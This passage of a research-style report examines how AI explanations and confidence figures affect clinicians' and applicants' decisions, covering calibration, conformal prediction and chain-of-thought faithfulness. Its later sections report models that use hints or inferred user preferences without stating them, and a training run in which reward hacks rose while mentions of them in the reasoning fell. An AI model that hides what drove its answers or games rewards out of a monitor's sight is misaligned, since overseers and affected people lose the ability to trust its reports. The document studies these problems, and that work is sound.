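He and colleagues also tested what happens when the explanation is wrong but the advice is not. In ten cases, they kept the recommended dose but scrambled the explanation, so that facts about the patient no longer matched their stated effects. Experts checked that the scrambled explanations made no medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. These explanations helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for junior clinicians.

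The measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it isn't clear whether clinicians chose worse doses, felt less sure, or both. Some may have noticed that the explanation was nonsense, which would normally be a good sign. But the recommended dose was as good as before, so rejecting it because of the explanation would have been a mistake.

A bad explanation is therefore an unreliable sign of bad advice. An irrelevant reason came with a wrong prediction in the Michigan experiment, but nonsensical reasons came with sound doses in the insulin experiment. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed it 91 percent of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was also right and 94 percent of the time if the reasoning was wrong. This suggests that they were judging the diagnosis by what they already knew and were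 not checking the steps.

### Why the reviews sound more positive

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Twenty-three of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions reported an improvement, and 24 of the 33 that measured trust reported an increase. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 53 studies on explanations or ways to communicate uncertainty, and 38 of them reported benefits. In 22, the format made a difference, and some formats increased clinicians' mental workload or made them rely on the software too much.

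These counts are weak evidence of whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons' result as a success because accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, but most of that rise came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In other studies, the system made no mistakes for clinicians to catch. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the advice was correct, so any explanation that made people follow the advice more often would have raised accuracy.

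Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the software on 86 percent of the images it had misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used designs intended to prevent overreliance. One deliberately made the software take more effort to use, and the other presented contrasting explanations, which its designers called "judicial". Many of the studies in the review are small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of the studies at high risk of bias.

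Clinicians may trust a system more without making better decisions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 clinicians diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI that presented its explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The clinicians trusted the highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy.

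That experiment could hardly have found an effect on accuracy, though. Clinicians chose among three answers and were right more than 95 percent of the time, even when the system was less reliable. Every condition also included an explanation, so there was no comparison with having none. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 experiments from several fields in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*. They say that researchers still lack a clear account of how the effects of explanations on people's perceptions lead to real outcomes.

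### Checking, experience and time

The more successful explanations tend to give clinicians something they can check. If software marks a spot on a mole as a feature typical of melanoma, a dermatologist can look at the spot and decide whether the feature is there, without knowing anything about the model. Explanations that show similar past cases also let clinicians make their own comparison. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, these explanations raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. The highlights in the Michigan study contained no definite claim for clinicians to check.

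Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if people can use them to verify the software's answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* disputes this, because a general warning that a model is unreliable can lead a clinician to give more weight to her own knowledge, even though it doesn't help her verify anything about the patient. That seems right, and it means that something other than an explanation of the individual prediction may sometimes be more useful. But to find out which prediction is wrong, she needs evidence about the case, which a general warning doesn't provide.

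The clinicians who most need help are often the least able to tell when it is bad. Junior clinicians gained the most from the insulin explanations when these were sound and were hurt the most when they were scrambled. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely to follow wrong advice. Küper and colleagues found that greater experience went with less reliance on AI, so a senior dermatologist may need a good reason to reconsider her first answer more than a warning about the software.

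Checking explanations also takes time. In the study by Chu and colleagues, flowcharts took clinicians longest to use and decision trees were the least demanding. Ud Din and colleagues ran an experiment in which 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers. As the explanations became more detailed, clinicians found them harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) notes that overreliance is often worse in urgent settings, where clinicians already have a lot to think about. A busy clinician will probably skip an explanation that takes as long to check as the diagnosis takes to make.

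### From written cases to wards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes and sets of images in which researchers planted many mistakes to study how people respond to them. Half the model's predictions were biased in the Michigan experiment, as were 30 percent of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment. Clinicians who use a product with far fewer errors might be less alert when one appears, but they also have more reason to be careful, because a real mistake could harm a patient.

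Vignettes also take away clinicians' main advantage over the software, which is that they can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. On a ward, an explanation that didn't help in a vignette might prompt a clinician to look again at the patient. But wards also have interruptions and alarms, so clinicians might not read an explanation that helped in a quiet experiment.

Ud Din and colleagues found one study that tested explanations live, with 45 emergency physicians. The software was accurate and highlighted the areas of the image behind its predictions, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. An explanation can't do much harm or good if clinicians don't act on the advice it explains.

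Users may not correct their mistakes as they gain experience with a system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as very or slightly sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, and the results showed that the labels made no difference, but they struggled to learn this. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will discover that a model is biased just by using it.

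Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions that Strong and colleagues reviewed measured patients' clinical outcomes. For sepsis alerts, where most alarms are false, clinicians may be more likely to ignore a true alarm than to act on a false one. The vignette experiments provide little evidence on whether explanations would make them pay more attention to the alarms. A hospital could test this by adding explanations to the alerts on some wards and not others, then comparing how many patients with sepsis got treatment late and how many without it got unnecessary antibiotics.

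## Should an explanation say how sure the system is?

Explaining why software made a prediction has done little to help clinicians spot incorrect predictions. A more direct method is to tell them how likely each prediction is to be right.

A confidence statement can be about a single prediction, the system's general record or the explanation itself. Suppose software reads a chest X-ray, diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a patch of the left lung. "There is an 80 percent chance that this patient has pneumonia" is about the prediction. "The software is right about 90 percent of patients" is about its general record. "We ran the explanation method ten times and it highlighted the same patch nine times" is about the explanation. Software with an excellent record may be little more accurate than a guess for a patient unlike any in its training data. An explanation can also be wrong when the advice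 is right, as in He and colleagues' experiment, which paired sound insulin doses with scrambled reasons.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, argue that decision makers need to know the model's accuracy, its confidence in the particular decision, and the confidence of the explanation itself. They discuss company directors, who under German law must check an outside expert's advice for plausibility or risk paying for the damage. A model's accuracy shows whether it is suited to this kind of work, and its confidence helps show whether it is suited to the case at hand. The explanation needs a separate confidence estimate because most explanation methods can misrepresent what the model did. Comparing several methods is only a partial substitute, because they can agree on a wrong explanation.

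### Calibration

A system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If software is 90 percent sure of its answer in each of 100 cases but is right in only 72, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. A doctor who trusted the 90 percent figure would expect 10 mistakes and get 28.

Researchers often combine the gaps at different confidence levels into one number, the *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose the same software is 60 percent sure in another 300 cases and right in 174 of them, or 58 percent. The gap there is 2 points, so the overall error is

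(100 × 18 + 300 × 2) / 400 = 6 points, or 0.06.

That looks respectable, but the 18-point gap is in the cases where a doctor is most likely to follow the advice.

A well-calibrated figure can also be useless. If 30 percent of a clinic's patients have a disease, software that gives every patient a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor tell who is ill. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found a similar problem in Jais, a small open language model. After a standard correction, its calibration error on Arabic exam questions was only 0.04, but it gave nearly every answer about the same low confidence. The chosen answer's lead over the alternatives was larger for a right answer than for a wrong one only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

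Measuring calibration requires knowing the right answers, which is sometimes impossible. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without software. A public database classed every image as healthy or diseased, but a panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged 23 indeterminate. The software raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent when their answers were scored against the database's labels. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant when they were scored against the panel's labels on the 27 clear images. For the other 23, nobody can say whether 90 percent confidence would have been justified.

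### Where the figure comes from

Many models calculate a number for each possible answer, and the numbers add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain that nothing in the calculation makes them match how often the model is right. Qwen, the other model Mariya tested, put more than 99 percent on its chosen answer for 69 percent of the English questions, but got only 66 percent of those right. Developers can bring confidence closer to accuracy by using past cases to adjust a single setting, called the temperature. In Mariya's tests, this removed 82 to 93 percent of the calibration error. The correction may fail when new cases differ from the past ones.

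It is easier to ask a language model how sure it is. This can be done even when outsiders can't see the model's probabilities, but the reply is generated text and may not match those probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with the right answer removed. The stated confidence of Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 99.8 percent, while the probabilities behind its answers averaged 66 percent.

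Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that even the best models it tested were overconfident by this measure. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Comparing answers from different models is a better check, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

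*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate. For a rate of 90 percent, developers might take 99 past patients with known diagnoses and note the probability the model gave to each correct diagnosis. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, say 0.15. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives pneumonia 0.60, heart failure 0.25 and everything else less than 0.15, the list is pneumonia and heart failure. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new patients come from the same population as the 99.

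But the guarantee is an average over many patients. The list could include the true diagnosis for 760 of 800 younger patients and 140 of 200 older ones, which is 90 percent overall but only 70 percent for the older group. Hullman and colleagues point out that even researchers sometimes describe the guarantee as if it applied to one person. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, says a list of two diseases at the 95 percent level means that the patient has one of them "with 95% probability".

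Software can also meet the guarantee by listing almost every possible answer, though a doctor would learn little from a list that rules out one diagnosis in ten. Mariya's lists hit the 90 percent target almost exactly, but on average they contained between 63 and 89 percent of the possible answers, depending on the model and language.

### How well calibrated are medical chatbots?

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model then rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, answering 90.4 percent of questions correctly, but ranked fifth for calibration. All six models are now at least a generation old,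 and newer ones may do better.

The error varied as much by subject as by model. Averaged across the six models, it ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine. A hospital that checks only the overall figure could therefore miss the specialties in which the model is most overconfident.

Exam questions always include the right answer among the options. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested what models do when it is missing. On 500 ordinary questions, GPT-5 was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.04. They then replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 38 percent. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81 to 69 percent, which was still far too high given how rarely it was right.

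The wording of the new option probably made the models look worse than they were. The questions still contained enough information and only the correct option was missing, so a model that knew the answer had some reason not to choose the new one. But every other option was wrong, and GPT-5 picked one with high confidence in 19 percent of cases.

Texts written for patients can also express high confidence when they are wrong. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested three older models and found that 88 percent of the worst errors came with high stated confidence. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

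### A traffic light for physicians

The best evidence that confidence information can help comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026. It tested a remedy for the problem seen in the 2025 automation bias trial, in which planted errors misled physicians. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them.

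One group saw only ChatGPT's advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a red, orange or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or nearly twice what was measured.

According to the trial's registration, the colour was based on the average of ratings given to the advice by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, not on ChatGPT's own confidence in its answer. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green meant that all three models were 100 percent confident. One of the three models rating the advice had therefore also supplied it.

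That may matter more outside the trial than in it. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. It might rate its own mistake highly, and the other two models might make the same mistake. The trial is good evidence that physicians can use a warning, but weaker evidence that a panel of models will give one when it is needed.

The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. This matters to a hospital because an accuracy figure is very easy to display, while the traffic light requires three models to assess every piece of advice. The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much came from the three with errors. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a planned trial with about 100 clinicians, would test one kind of confidence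 information separately by showing some predictions with a 95 percent interval and others without. Half of all the predictions would be misleading.

### When a high figure misleads

Showing a high probability makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), Sümer, Huber and colleagues had 31 geneticists diagnose rare syndromes from photographs, before and after seeing a model's predictions with their probabilities. The model gave one person with Kabuki syndrome a different diagnosis, with a probability of 89.5 percent. When the model was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by about 21 points. They generally liked seeing the probabilities, but those who found them more useful did not improve more. Every participant saw the probabilities, so the study can't show whether wrong predictions would have reduced accuracy less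 without them.

Low confidence figures seem to make clinicians more careful. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians assessed breast ultrasound images. When the software's confidence was below 90 percent, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. This may be partly because those images were harder.

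Rezaeian and colleagues also report that confidence figures of 90 percent or more lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and they attribute the drop to overreliance. That result is doubtful because, in the same analysis, a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low figures was nowhere near significant, which is hard to reconcile with a significant drop of 1.5 points.

Showing uncertainty scores doesn't always stop people from accepting wrong predictions. In a small test in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores while classifying blood cells, but still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. For some of those predictions, the uncertainty score was low, so it gave the experts no warning.

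Inexperienced clinicians find it harder to reject a wrong number, just as they do other wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that advanced radiology trainees gave wrong estimates of breast cancer risk a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while those early in their training gave them 3. A patient would presumably find it even harder to tell that an estimate was wrong.

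Seeing where software is uncertain can also make clinicians faster. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. Those who also saw where the software was uncertain trusted it more and took about 39 seconds per review instead of 45. They may have been faster because they looked in the right places or because they checked less.

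### Misread numbers and empty warnings

The word "confidence" on a screen can mean several things. The software in Baltay and colleagues' study displayed how far the model's probability was from 50 percent, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. If the model gave an image a 75 percent chance of showing arthritis, the students saw a confidence of 50 percent, which many people would take to mean an even chance.

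Organisations can give a general warning, such as "AI results may contain errors", instead of a number. This may protect a hospital, which can later show that it warned the patient. But patients can't use the warning to judge their own results, because the same sentence appears on clear and doubtful scans. Fresz and colleagues observe that decision makers typically want to avoid liability, and advise them to keep explanations on file for their defence. That is reasonable, but a statement written mainly for a lawsuit is likely to be vague.

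A more useful statement would give the measured record for cases like the patient's:

> When the software was this confident about earlier patients, it was right about 72 in every 100. We recommend a biopsy to find out whether it is right about you.

The software's own figure might have been 90 percent. The patient doesn't need to understand calibration if she is given the measured figure instead, and she learns from the second sentence what will happen next.

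The hospital could also show advice only when confidence is high, as *Just how sure are you?* (2026) suggests for systems that advise clinicians. Qwen's error rate fell from 44 to 10 percent when Mariya counted only the one-fifth of English questions on which its preference was clearest. But doctors would then get no advice on the other four-fifths, which may include the cases where they most want a second opinion. The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is.

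### What could an applicant do with the figure?

A clinician who sees that the system's confidence is low can examine the patient again or order another test before deciding. A rejected applicant sees the confidence figure after the decision, and mainly needs it to judge whether to ask for a review.

Suppose a hiring model estimates each applicant's chance of doing the job well, and the employer rejects everyone below 50 percent. If the model is well calibrated, an estimate of 45 percent means that 45 of every 100 applicants with that score would have done the job well. An applicant with that score has a good reason to ask for a review and send more evidence. With an estimate of 5 percent, she would probably do better to apply elsewhere, unless she knows of a mistake in her record.

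An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done, so the system's confidence figure is least reliable for the people who would find it in a rejection letter. A hospital is in a better position because it can follow up patients the software cleared and see whether they became ill.

Information about the software's overall record may be more useful to her if it is specific. She can't act on "Our software is right about 85 percent of applicants," but from "Our software tends to underrate people who trained abroad" she would know to ask for a review and what to send. It could also help her to know what share of equally accurate models would have accepted her, which the employer can calculate without knowing how well she would have done the job. She also needs to know how reliable an explanation is before she spends a year gaining the experience it recommends.

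Fresz and colleagues warn that confidence figures can help outsiders work out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. But one figure in a letter reveals little, and an employer worried about privacy could say only that the applicant was close to the pass mark. In Colorado, knowing that could help a rejected applicant decide whether to use her new right to ask for a human review.

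## What changed when systems began to explain themselves in words?

A hospital can check a confidence figure by counting how often the software was right. A reason is harder to check. If a language model writes that an applicant was rejected because she has never managed staff, she can confirm that she never has, but not that this had anything to do with her rejection. Organisations explained automated decisions long before software could write such sentences, and there was a fairly clear way to prove each older kind of explanation wrong.

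### From reason codes to reasoning

American lenders that scored applicants by points explained refusals with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of employment" that credit law required. They wrote these for both the applicant and any regulator who might ask to see the refusal letter. A reason code is wrong if the applicant lost more points on something the letter leaves out, which anyone with the scorecard can quickly check.

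LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) offered a way to explain models that were too complicated for a scorecard. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) lists their common uses as validating and debugging models, complying with regulations and auditing, so their readers are mostly people who build or inspect models. They can check a SHAP chart by recalculating it with the same model and comparison group. Counterfactual explanations are better suited to the person the decision affects, and they are even easier to refute. If a bank says that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan, someone can enter the higher income and see whether the loan is approved.

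Chain-of-thought prompting followed in 2022, and language models could soon write a fluent rationale for almost any output. Meske and colleagues describe the change as a move from asking "How did the algorithm decide?" to asking "Why does this make sense?" In their example, software recommends changing the dose of a medicine. A feature chart might give age a score of +0.12 and kidney function +0.15, but the clinician wants to know why the new dose makes medical sense for this patient. In *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues hope explanation will stop being a "regulatory checkbox" and start to influence how developers choose data and set training goals.

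| Explanation | Mainly written for | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | The applicant and the regulator | A bigger loss of points on a factor the letter leaves out |
| Feature attribution | Developers and auditors | A recalculation with the same model and comparison group |
| Counterfactual | The decision subject | One run of the model with the changed facts |
| Rationale or chain of thought | Anyone who can read | Many runs with changed facts, compared with the text |

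A rejected applicant can follow a written rationale without training, but a single run of the model isn't enough to show that it's wrong. To find out whether her lack of management experience mattered, someone would have to add management experience to her application, run the model again several times, and compare its answers with the reasons it gave. She can't do this herself unless the employer gives her access to the model.

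### Hints and swapped facts

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation *incomplete* if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that did not. Researchers usually test for incompleteness by adding something to the input that influences the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it.

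*CRoS* (2026) sets out one version of the procedure. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and ask again. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted one. A second language model then reads the model's reasoning and judges whether that reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If 50 of 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those 50, the score is 20 percent. The other 150 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. The questions are open-ended because a model choosing from four options would sometimes pick the hinted answer by chance.

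Another test changes one fact about a case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a language model that assesses heart disease in two patients whose descriptions differ only in age. If age causes the model to give different answers, a faithful explanation should mention it. A single changed answer is weak evidence, because many models answer the same question differently on different runs, so testers repeat the question. Matton and colleagues did this in a hiring example, where GPT-3.5 tended to prefer whichever candidate was the woman but never gave gender as a reason in its explanations.

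Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. The question can shape the written reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or the model can answer directly from the question, in which case the text has no effect. If a tester deletes or corrupts the reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model probably took the direct route. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) and Paul and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in such tests, especially in larger models. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

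According to the same summary, a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful on tasks that the model can't do without writing out the steps. The reasoning therefore seems more trustworthy for a long calculation of someone's benefits than for a yes-or-no judgement on a CV, which a model can probably make without writing anything.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem of explanations that leave out what influenced the answer. Some of their questions described two people or groups who differed in one characteristic, such as age, race or disability, and asked something the text left open. One describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material. It also says who was taking notes and who was answering confidently. Models sometimes followed a stereotype without mentioning it. In the panel example, a model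 that did so could cite the note-taking or the confident answers as a more acceptable reason.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, ran the hint test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. These models also often used a hint without acknowledging it. The result mattered for much more than what to tell an applicant, because developers had hoped to supervise such models by reading their reasoning.

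### Newer models and less obvious cues

Companies have since replaced the models in those studies, but newer models' explanations still leave out factors that influenced their answers. Luo and colleagues tested two small open models from 2026 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with hints. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B's explanation mentioned it 22.5 percent of the time and Gemma-4-12B's 12 percent.

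They also told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The explanations then matched what influenced the answers more closely, probably because the hint swayed fewer answers. But when the hint still changed an answer, Qwen's explanations now mentioned it only 1.9 percent of the time, and Gemma's never did. If an employer tells its model to ignore applicants' ages, fewer decisions might similarly depend on age, but the explanations of those that still do might not mention it.

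A hint in the question is easier to notice than most real influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The cue either summarizes the user's politics plainly or provides raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a lookup, as if the model had searched the user's files.

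Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Among answers that followed the user's preference, they measured how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue, since it can mention that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side without connecting the two.

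All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a lookup than from the user's message. The gap between these two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. In every condition, an average of 43 to 58 percent of the models' answers followed the preference, so the cues the models did not mention influenced them about as much as the others. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

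The exact percentages depend on the language model that graded the reasoning. A second grader found stated decisions more often in every model, though it confirmed the main comparisons. Political questions also differ greatly from questions about sepsis or payroll. But decision software in hospitals and HR departments usually gets its facts by looking up records, and the reasoning was least informative when models got their facts that way. If a hiring assistant infers from a manager's old emails that he dislikes career changers, its written reasons may well not mention the manager.

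### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Hint tests can only detect failures, and they detect fewer as models become less likely to follow hints. Mayne and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps predict what the model will do in a similar case. Knowing why a model gave one answer should make that prediction more accurate.

In their experiment, a language model answers a question about one case and explains its answer. Five other models see the question, the answer and a similar case, and predict what the first model will say about the similar case. They do this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of their mistakes that the explanation corrects:

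(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose the predictors are right about 70 of 100 similar cases without the explanation and 79 with it. They make 9 fewer mistakes out of the original 30, so the explanation scores 0.30. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees who leave their jobs. In most pairs, the similar case was another record from the same dataset that differed in no more than two features, which avoids the unrealistic cases that random editing can create. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37.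 The best corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

Explanations misled all five predictors about 15 percent of the time with Qwen 3 0.6B, one of the smallest models, and about 7 percent of the time with the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, and its explanation cited "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Someone who believed the principle was the reason for the first choice would have predicted the second one wrongly.

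Explanations helped least in moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.43 for diabetes. But Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding social bias in general. In the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing sex, race or age did not. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

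A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 30 and 36 percent, compared with 28 to 33 percent for the replacements. They scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even for the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning beforehand that they could copy from. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model that had only the question and the answer.

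The predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show that a patient or a recruiter could use the explanations equally well. A score below 1 also doesn't always mean that an explanation was at fault, because a model that answers inconsistently is partly unpredictable. Even a predictor given Qwen3-32B's most likely answer every time would have scored only 0.78, while the explanations reached 0.36.

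The averages also don't show how explanations perform in the cases that matter most to someone disputing a decision. Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to questions they had selected because a hint changed the answer. The explanations scored −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B, which is compatible with no effect, and −0.19 for Gemma-4-12B, which is not. Explanations can therefore be informative in ordinary cases but misleading in the cases where something improper influenced the answer.

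### Removing what the explanation leaves out

In September 2026 Luo and colleagues proposed a way to deal with omitted factors that doesn't require the model to mention them. The model answers and explains as usual. A second model lists the facts in the question, marks those the explanation cites as reasons, and deletes the rest. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing its earlier response, and this second answer is used as the final one. In a hiring case, if the explanation cites only skills and age, the second answer is based on an application that doesn't mention gender.

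On the hint questions, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method also made the explanations better predictors of behaviour, though the margins of error were wide. Its perfect score on the hint test is guaranteed by its design, because it deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't name.

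The method changes the decision to fit the explanation, though most people would expect the reverse. This is reasonable if the fact missing from the explanation was irrelevant, as a stray hint or an applicant's gender usually is. But a model might rightly lower a patient's dose because of her kidney disease and fail to mention the disease, and the second answer would then ignore it. The method also cannot remove a fact's influence when it also works through another fact, as gender can through a year of maternity leave.

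The applicant also never learns which facts swayed the first answer. An employer could find out by running the system several times with all the facts and several times without those the explanation didn't cite as reasons. If removing them regularly turns a rejection into an interview, at least one of them mattered, and the employer can restore them one at a time to find it. A record of those comparisons might be more useful to an auditor than the explanation.

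### When training penalises the words

A developer who wants better explanations might reward a model for reasons that people find acceptable and penalise it for those they don't. A training run at Google shows how this can go wrong. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google measured the effect on reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly.

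During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. A supervisor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

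This was one small run that did not contribute to any product. But Google had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model wrote about hacks roughly as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the model in the first run stopped writing about hacks because the grader could see its reasoning.

Other companies have accidentally put pressure on written reasoning, with less clear results. OpenAI graded some models' reasoning by mistake, and its account included evidence that the reasoning had not become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses similar incidents and warns that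 misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. Later models could also partly inherit the problem if developers use earlier models' reasoning to start their training.

The effect probably depends on whether the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the answer. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict from those that are aligned or unrelated. The two probably conflicted in Google's run, where a hack could still improve the grade but mentioning it could lower the grade, so the model could do best by hacking and not writing about it.

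A company could easily create the same conflict in hiring. Suppose it trains a model to predict which applicants recruiters will choose, and also trains it to write explanations that people rate as professional. If the recruiters favour younger applicants, using age makes the predictions more accurate, but mentioning age lowers the rating. Even if nobody at the company intended it, training would then tend to produce a model that uses age without mentioning it.

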